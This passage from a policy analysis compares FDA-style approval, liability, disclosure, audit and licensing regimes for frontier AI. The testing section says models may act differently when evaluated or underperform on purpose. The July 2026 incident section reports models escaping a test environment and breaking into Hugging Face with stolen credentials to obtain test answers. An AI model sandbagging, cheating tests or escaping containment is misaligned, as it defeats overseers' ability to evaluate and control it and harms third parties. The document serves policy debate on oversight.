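| Supplier retrains the model | Day 2 | Day 32, or day 62 if the NSA extends | Day 2 if a change control plan covers it, otherwise about day 158 |
| Original developer changes its model, and the supplier adapts it again | Day 2 | Up to day 122 | As above |

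The first column assumes that both companies already take part in the Energy Department's programme and have answered its requests. The second assumes that retraining counts as a substantial modification and that the NSA takes all the time it is allowed. The third uses the recent average of 156 days for a 510(k) clearance. The FDA does not normally require a new clearance for a change that only strengthens security, but retraining can change how the tool ranks every patient, not only those whose letters were tampered with.

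Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a supplier's main danger is failing to realise that the law applies to it. A developer includes anybody who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system, but a medical software company could easily assume that the law covers only the company that trained the original model. If it learned of its mistake on day 14, it would already owe at least $14 million, and it could not lawfully send hospitals the fix until it had joined the evaluation program. The bill sets no deadline for the department to admit a company.

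The two companies' duties also overlap. The department can ask the supplier for the model's weights, but a supplier that uses the model through the developer's servers does not have them. The department probably already has a copy from the developer's own evaluation. A sensible official would accept that copy, but the bill does not require this.

Under the American AI Security Act, how long hospitals wait depends on whether the supplier counts as a developer and whether its retraining counts as substantial. If both are true, hospitals wait 30 or 60 days while the NSA checks an urgency program for its ability to build weapons. If the original developer also has to change its model, the NSA could review it once when the developer finishes and again after the supplier adapts it, which could extend the wait to 120 days after day 2.

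The FDA's review can make the wait longer still. If the supplier files with both agencies on day 2, it finishes on about day 158, but the NSA may recommend a change to the device during the FDA's review. If the supplier waits for the NSA's recommendations so that the FDA sees the final version, it finishes on about day 218.

If the regulations instead apply only to the company that trained the original model, there is no delay, but retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, and nobody outside the supplier would check whether the new version gives more help with a cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its threshold of 10^26 computing operations counts the original training together with later fine-tuning. A modified model is therefore not exempt merely because the fine-tuning was small.

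Under both bills, the Energy Department and the NSA would look for dangerous capabilities, not for errors in ranking patients. If the supplier treats the retraining as only a security change, or if the supplier's change control plan covers the retraining, no agency checks before use that the repaired tool still recognises a heart attack. The only safeguard is the supplier's own tests and any the hospital runs.

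The regulations could easily shorten the delay without abandoning review by letting a developer install an urgent security fix immediately, tell the NSA the same day and submit the new version within, say, 15 days. The FDA used a similar arrangement in March 2020 for COVID-19 tests that laboratories developed themselves.

### When the reviewer misses the deadline

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release a model if the NSA had neither finished nor extended its review by day 30, or had still not finished by day 60. Under Jayapal's framework, a high-risk system could not be released until a reviewer approved it, however long that took. FDA clearance works the same way, which is why Bayesian Health's sepsis alarm could wait far longer than the agency's goal for review time.

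Whether an agency's silence counts as approval or refusal matters only when reviews run past the deadline. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, and an agency finishes 60% of its reviews by then and the rest by day 90. Developers could release the other 40% of models unreviewed on day 30 if silence counts as approval, but would have to wait until day 90 if it counts as refusal.

The earlier rule for when review is worth its cost shows which is better. As before, suppose each model has a 1% chance of being seriously harmful, a finished review catches half of the harmful ones, and each day of delay costs $100,000 in lost benefits. Per model, on average:

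- extra harm averted if silence means refusal: 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $2 million
- extra benefit lost: 0.4 × 0.99 × 60 days × $100,000 ≈ $2.4 million

Consent is slightly better than refusal when a harmful model would do $1 billion of damage. They are equal at about $1.2 billion, and at $10 billion refusal averts $20 million at the same cost of $2.4 million. A rule that suits office software can therefore be wrong for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, even if reviewers take equally long with both.

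It also matters whether the developer can withdraw the model. If a model runs on its developer's own servers, the NSA could keep testing after the deadline, and the developer could switch the model off if the NSA found a problem. A developer can't recall published weights. Congress could treat a missed deadline as approval for hosted models and as refusal for open-weight ones, though open-weight developers would object that an understaffed agency could then keep their models off the market without giving a reason.

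If a model may be released when the agency misses its deadline, the developer gains by submitting its documents late, unless the clock stops while the agency waits for them, as it does at the FDA. Reviewers running out of time also have a reason to issue broad recommendations on day 59 to stop the release, and the developer would then have to satisfy demands that nobody had thought through.

If an agency's silence counts as refusal, developers have a strong reason to submit a complete file, but an official who fears blame can avoid deciding. An explicit refusal would come with reasons that the company could challenge in court. The company can also sue over unreasonable delay, but that is slow and usually wins only a court order telling the agency to decide.

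The choice also affects whether companies want the agency to be well funded. Under a refusal rule, budget cuts delay every release, so companies will lobby for more reviewers or pay for them, as device makers do through FDA fees. Under a consent rule, Congress could end most reviews by cutting staff, without repealing the law, and companies would have little reason to object.

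## Arguments for and against requiring approval

Proposals for an AI regulator modelled on the FDA predate the chatbots they now mostly concern. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt argued that developers should need a federal agency's approval before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms, such as those that drive cars, assist in surgery or run the power grid. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues applied the idea to general-purpose models. They suggested requiring a licence to release the riskiest models widely, and possibly to develop them, but thought this could be excessive for the models of 2023.

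Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), arguing that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly because the product under review is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval but lists several reforms that governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models.

By 2026, supporters of required approval included people whose own companies would need it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that frontier models should be tested and audited, as aeroplanes are, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body backed by the government and funded by industry. Laboratories would at first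 submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's tests to enter the US market (TechCentral, *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, also wants an FDA-style system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

### Who pays when something goes wrong

An AI developer keeps the revenue from a release but may pay for only part of the damage if the model causes a disaster. The October 2026 Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* traces this problem to company law, under which shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The law allows this limit because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can usually pay the victims, but nothing can compensate for a catastrophe.

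Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, so the expected damage to society is $100 billion. The owners of a company worth $2 trillion, roughly the article's valuation of Anthropic, can lose at most $2 trillion, so their expected loss is $20 billion. A release that earns them $50 billion is therefore attractive to them, although the expected damage is twice as large.

Opponents reply that regulators do not bear the full consequences of their mistakes either. An official who approves a harmful model will face a public inquiry, but hardly anybody will blame her for a useful model that arrived six months late. Requiring approval therefore moves the decision from a developer who is too bold to a regulator who is probably too cautious. For ordinary accidents, which a large company can afford to pay for, court-ordered damages correct the developer's incentives without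 adding this excess caution. The argument that developers do not pay for all the harm they cause is much stronger when the harm exceeds the company's assets or when money cannot repair it.

For irreversible harms, it makes sense to check the developer rather than its customers. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) notes that the leading developers often know more than their customers about testing methods and signs of catastrophic risk, and can act before a dangerous ability spreads. But developers do not always know a customer's contracts, its local regulations or how much damage a particular action could do. Reviewing the developer could therefore identify a model that helps to build weapons, but is unlikely to reveal that a hospital is using a safe model badly.

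In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) question whether AI models add much danger. A widely reported study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that chatbots could point students towards potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They suggest that controls on laboratories and raw materials may work better than controls on models, and note that a similar panic over synthetic biology in 2010 faded.

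Their general point, which Anthropic also made about Fable 5, is sound, but their evidence is old. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, since models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Controls on materials for biological weapons are worthwhile whatever rules apply to models. Anderljung and colleagues also want companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

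### Evidence that nobody would otherwise gather

Tutt's main argument for approval is that it makes a company support its claims with evidence. His example is a self-driving program that must match the safety per mile of a typical car in 2012. The agency would help design studies that could prove the program meets this standard. It could approve the program for motorways only and penalise anybody who marketed it for city streets. Buyers cannot make these checks themselves, because the algorithms are opaque and their worst errors may be rare.

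The history of sepsis alarms supports requiring approval before release. Bayesian Health agreed with the FDA on a definition of sepsis before its alarm was cleared. By contrast, hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's model, which the FDA had not reviewed, and outside researchers documented its weaknesses three years later. The antibody tests of 2020 are a more obvious example of products being used before their flaws were found.

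Critics can answer that a company gathers only the required evidence. Most AI medical devices reach the US market by comparison with an older device, and Abulibdeh and colleagues found only three with registered trials that measured patient outcomes. Requiring approval under a weak standard may do harm if buyers take approval as proof that a product works. Anderljung and colleagues add that rules written too early can become hard to change, so companies keep gathering evidence on outdated risks. These objections support a better standard only if someone knows how to write one.

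### Testing a model with no fixed use

Guha and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to test foundation models properly before release. Tests before sale work best when they imitate how people will use a product, as crash tests imitate common accidents. Foundation models have no particular task, and their developers cannot list all the uses in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also lists uncertainty about effects on later users as a difficulty in deciding whether to release a model.

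A capable model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. It could refuse dangerous requests during the review and comply afterwards, or perform badly on purpose. Even if only some models do this, it can undermine the case for review. In the first worked example, review was worthwhile if it caught half of all harmful models, but not if it caught fewer than about 40%. If 30% of the models it would have caught hid their abilities instead, the catch rate would fall from 50% to 35%.

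Supporters reply that a reviewer does not have to certify every use. Anderljung and colleagues want tests for a short list of abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, causing catastrophic damage through cyberattacks or evading human control. Sector regulators can judge the rest, as the FDA already does for medical products. This makes the task manageable, but testers can prove that a model has an ability more easily than that it lacks one. If they fail to get a model to write a working attack, they may have used the wrong prompts, or somebody may later give the model better tools.

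A safety case is a more promising answer. The developer submits a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step, and the reviewer looks for the weakest step. Operators of nuclear power stations already do something similar. The argument can rest partly on safeguards and monitoring, so it can still be sound if one test misses something. But the reviewer has a lot of discretion, so governments need expert staff, whom they struggle to hire.

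### What approval has done to medicines and devices

Delay also harms people, although they are harder to identify than those a product injures. The Abundance Institute, a US think tank, argued in May 2026 that requiring approval would slow deployment, raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Some of the people harmed are easy to identify in cybersecurity, where White House opposition to wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model denied a tool for finding software flaws to organisations that wanted to repair their own systems.

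Medicine has the longest record of such delays. The table gives the main results that Guha and colleagues collect.

| Subject | Data | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | New drug applications, 1986–1992 and 2018 | Median fell from 2.8 years to 10.1 months | The FDA may have saved time by accepting less evidence |
| Cost of development | 63 of 355 new medicines approved in 2009–2018 | Median of $1.141 billion | Includes research that companies would do without the FDA |
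| Competition | Novel high-risk devices approved in 2001–2018 | Meaningful competition came only from established companies | No comparison with a market without approval |
| Quality of care | Health services that states began to license | Quality improved | Licences covered people, not products |

The first row compares slightly different groups, because the older figure includes priority applications and the newer one only standard ones. Even so, a fall of nearly two years shows that the length of a review is partly a choice. Measuring what patients gained from faster access and lost from thinner evidence would require a separate study of their health.

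Hinton uses a figure similar to the one in the second row. He told a podcast that persuading the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least such a requirement, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). But most of that money is spent on discovering and testing medicines, so the figure is a poor estimate of the cost that approval adds. The sample also covers fewer than a fifth of the medicines approved in the period.

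These results carry over to AI only in part. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, so a company can spread the cost of review over many years of sales. A medicine that sells for 12 years loses about 7% of that time to a ten-month review. Under the same review, a frontier model superseded within ten months would never go on sale. A developer that updated its model every week would be about 44 versions ahead of the submitted one by the end of the review.

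The FDA's change control plans let makers of narrow devices avoid repeated reviews, but the developer of a general model would find it harder to list the model's future changes and the test each must pass.

Software can be tested much faster than drugs because testers can run thousands of automated trials in a day and do not have to wait for patients to recover or die. This makes a 30-day review at least conceivable. Mowshowitz writes that tests by CAISI have not appreciably slowed releases, but those tests had no consequences for the developer. A company that could fail a test would probably dispute the results.

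### Large firms and friendly regulators

Approval can protect the companies it is meant to control. Guha and colleagues expect licensing to concentrate the market and, if the rules are onerous enough, to act as a partial ban. They also consider licensing especially prone to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations.

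Support from the laboratories' leaders fits this suspicion. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised Hassabis's proposal within a day. Under the proposal, the laboratories would pay for the body that tested them, although independent experts would hold a majority on its board.

Independent experts are scarce. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry. Many academics depend on companies for computing. She adds that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

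Several remedies could reduce these problems. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for small developers, a waiting period before officials can join companies they regulated, and rotation of staff. But an exemption based on size can cover a model that should need approval, since OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a better definition. It counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A start-up would face review only once its models came within that range.

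Anyone worried about regulatory capture should also compare approval with the current US system. Neil Chilson, a critic of approval quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that arbitrary, informal decisions favour the well connected and can be worse than formal rules. Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who now works at OpenAI, predicted in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. Mowshowitz favours a formal procedure for only the largest models but doubts that this government would run one well. These criticisms support a written law with narrow triggers more than they count against approval itself.

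### Models that never reach the gate

Guha and colleagues expect widespread evasion, since anybody can copy software and overseas suppliers would profit from demand for unapproved models. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral points out that he does not say how a US body would compel Chinese developers to submit theirs. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, argues that broad access makes people safer than technical barriers do.

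Review prevents less harm if a comparable model soon becomes available elsewhere. In the first worked example, blocking a harmful model prevented $1 billion of damage. Suppose this damage would build up evenly over a year, and a foreign model with the same abilities appears after six months. Blocking the American model then prevents only $500 million of damage. The expected benefit of review falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, below its cost of about $3.97 million.

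The same calculation also shows when an approval requirement is worth having even though some people can evade it. Six months may be enough to repair the software flaws that a model can find, which makes the time worth more than the simple sum suggests. The time is worth far less against a biological weapon, because defences take years to develop. A government can also keep an unapproved foreign service out of hospitals and public agencies, even though it cannot stop a determined criminal from downloading a model's weights.

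### Approval and free speech

US courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, which is government action that stops speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Code can also count as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a licensing rule for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but a developer who wants to publish model weights could make the same argument against an approval requirement.

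*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that requiring approval would be constitutional, citing the regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models. The comparison works well for a service that runs on the developer's servers and carries out tasks, because the government would be regulating what the product does. It works less well for publishing model weights, and worst for a review that judged a chatbot's opinions, such as a US version of China's test for socialist core values, which would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

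How an approval process works may matter as much as what it reviews. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted film censorship only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to enforce a refusal and carried the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government must persuade a judge, comes closest to meeting these conditions. If a court decided that model weights were speech, a rule that treated an agency's silence as refusal would be much harder to defend.

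### A break-in before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* gives the company's account:

1. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such requests.
2. The test environment was isolated, except that the models could install software packages through an internal server.
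3. The models found an unknown flaw in that server's software, moved through OpenAI's research systems and reached the open internet.
4. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws, they got into its production database.

Approval before release would not have prevented this attack, because nobody had proposed to release these versions. The attack also makes the objection about testing more serious, since the models tried to cheat on the test. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will not escape.

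Other risks arise before release. An employee could misuse a version without safeguards, or a thief could steal it. Developers now use models to build the next ones, and Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A model could subtly falsify an experiment, and researchers would struggle to notice because they do not yet know the right answer.

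### Approval before training or internal use

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023. They argued that a model could have large effects before release through theft, small trials or internal use, and so considered licences for development. The 2025 proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would begin with notice of planned training runs and have a developer submit evidence of a model's expected abilities, its security arrangements and its plans for testing. Large runs are expensive and take a lot of planning, so a review that overlapped with the planning might add little delay.

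The weakness of requiring approval before training is that the reviewer must judge a model that does not exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues themselves argue for regulation partly because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. An agency could check before training whether a company can keep the model's weights secure, but it could only guess what the model will be able to do.

Approval before internal use would happen when there is already a model to examine. Lorica (2026), who is generally sceptical of new AI regulation, writes in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that it is practical in principle to make laboratories evaluate a model before using it to develop its successor. But he asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model is safe enough. Evaluating a model also means running it before it is approved, and the July attack happened during an evaluation.

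Licensing the place where testing happens avoids that problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compares the attack to an aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board. US law requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft and restricts how they fly. It also requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens to register, pass security checks and accept inspections. The law could similarly require an AI laboratory to hold a licence before it tests any model with reduced safeguards.

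Inspectors would probably not have found the previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server, but they could have required a network with no route to the internet, which would have made the flaw much less useful to the models. Such a requirement would make tests less realistic and research slower, including research on safety. Inspectors would also find it harder to detect an unlicensed experiment inside a company than an unapproved product on sale, so the rule would need to protect employees who report violations. China's filing system avoids this problem by excluding internal use.

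### Liability, disclosure, audit and recall

Each alternative to approval would have had a different effect on the July attack.

| Tool | Likely effect in July 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Hugging Face could claim its losses | Cannot compensate for a catastrophe |
| Disclosure under California law | OpenAI would describe its internal risks, but might not have to report the attack | No minimum standard of safety |
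| Independent audit | An auditor could have criticised the test network beforehand | Depends on the standard and the auditor's independence |
| Recall or shutdown | Staff could stop the agents once they noticed | Useless for weights that others hold |
| Approval before release | None | Comes too late |
| Licence for testing | Could have required a disconnected network | Slows research |

Liability applies to every use, including ones that no reviewer imagined, and leaves the decision to the developer, who knows the product best. Tutt objects that victims often cannot trace harm to an algorithm or to the person responsible for it, so courts respond too slowly. This objection did not apply in July, because OpenAI identified its own models within days and can afford to pay. It would apply to a hiring or triage program that was slightly unfair to thousands of people, none of whom could see the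 pattern.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report regularly to the state on risks from internal use. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". It is meant to produce evidence for later rules, so that the state can avoid adopting bad rules too early without waiting until the harm is done. This is a strong argument while tests are immature, and requiring disclosure does little harm if the risks turn out to be small.

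Verification is still limited. According to Transformer, California receives the reports on internal use privately and has one adviser to review them, and the law sets no minimum quality for safety practices. The lawyer Mackenzie Arnold notes that the Hugging Face attack apparently did not meet the definition of a reportable incident in the laws of California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, but it waited at least ten weeks to disclose that another unreleased model had broken out and posted test results online.

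Audits could make such reports more trustworthy. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but the auditors will not judge whether the plans are adequate. A company with a modest plan could therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious plan. Guha and colleagues warn that audits can be expensive and that auditors may lose their independence. If a company may not release a model without a favourable audit, the audit becomes much like approval and needs the same agreed standard that critics say is missing.

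The power to recall a model can replace approval only if the model runs on the developer's servers. This power would be most useful if developers had to keep logs and report serious incidents quickly, because officials cannot recall a model for a fault they don't know about.
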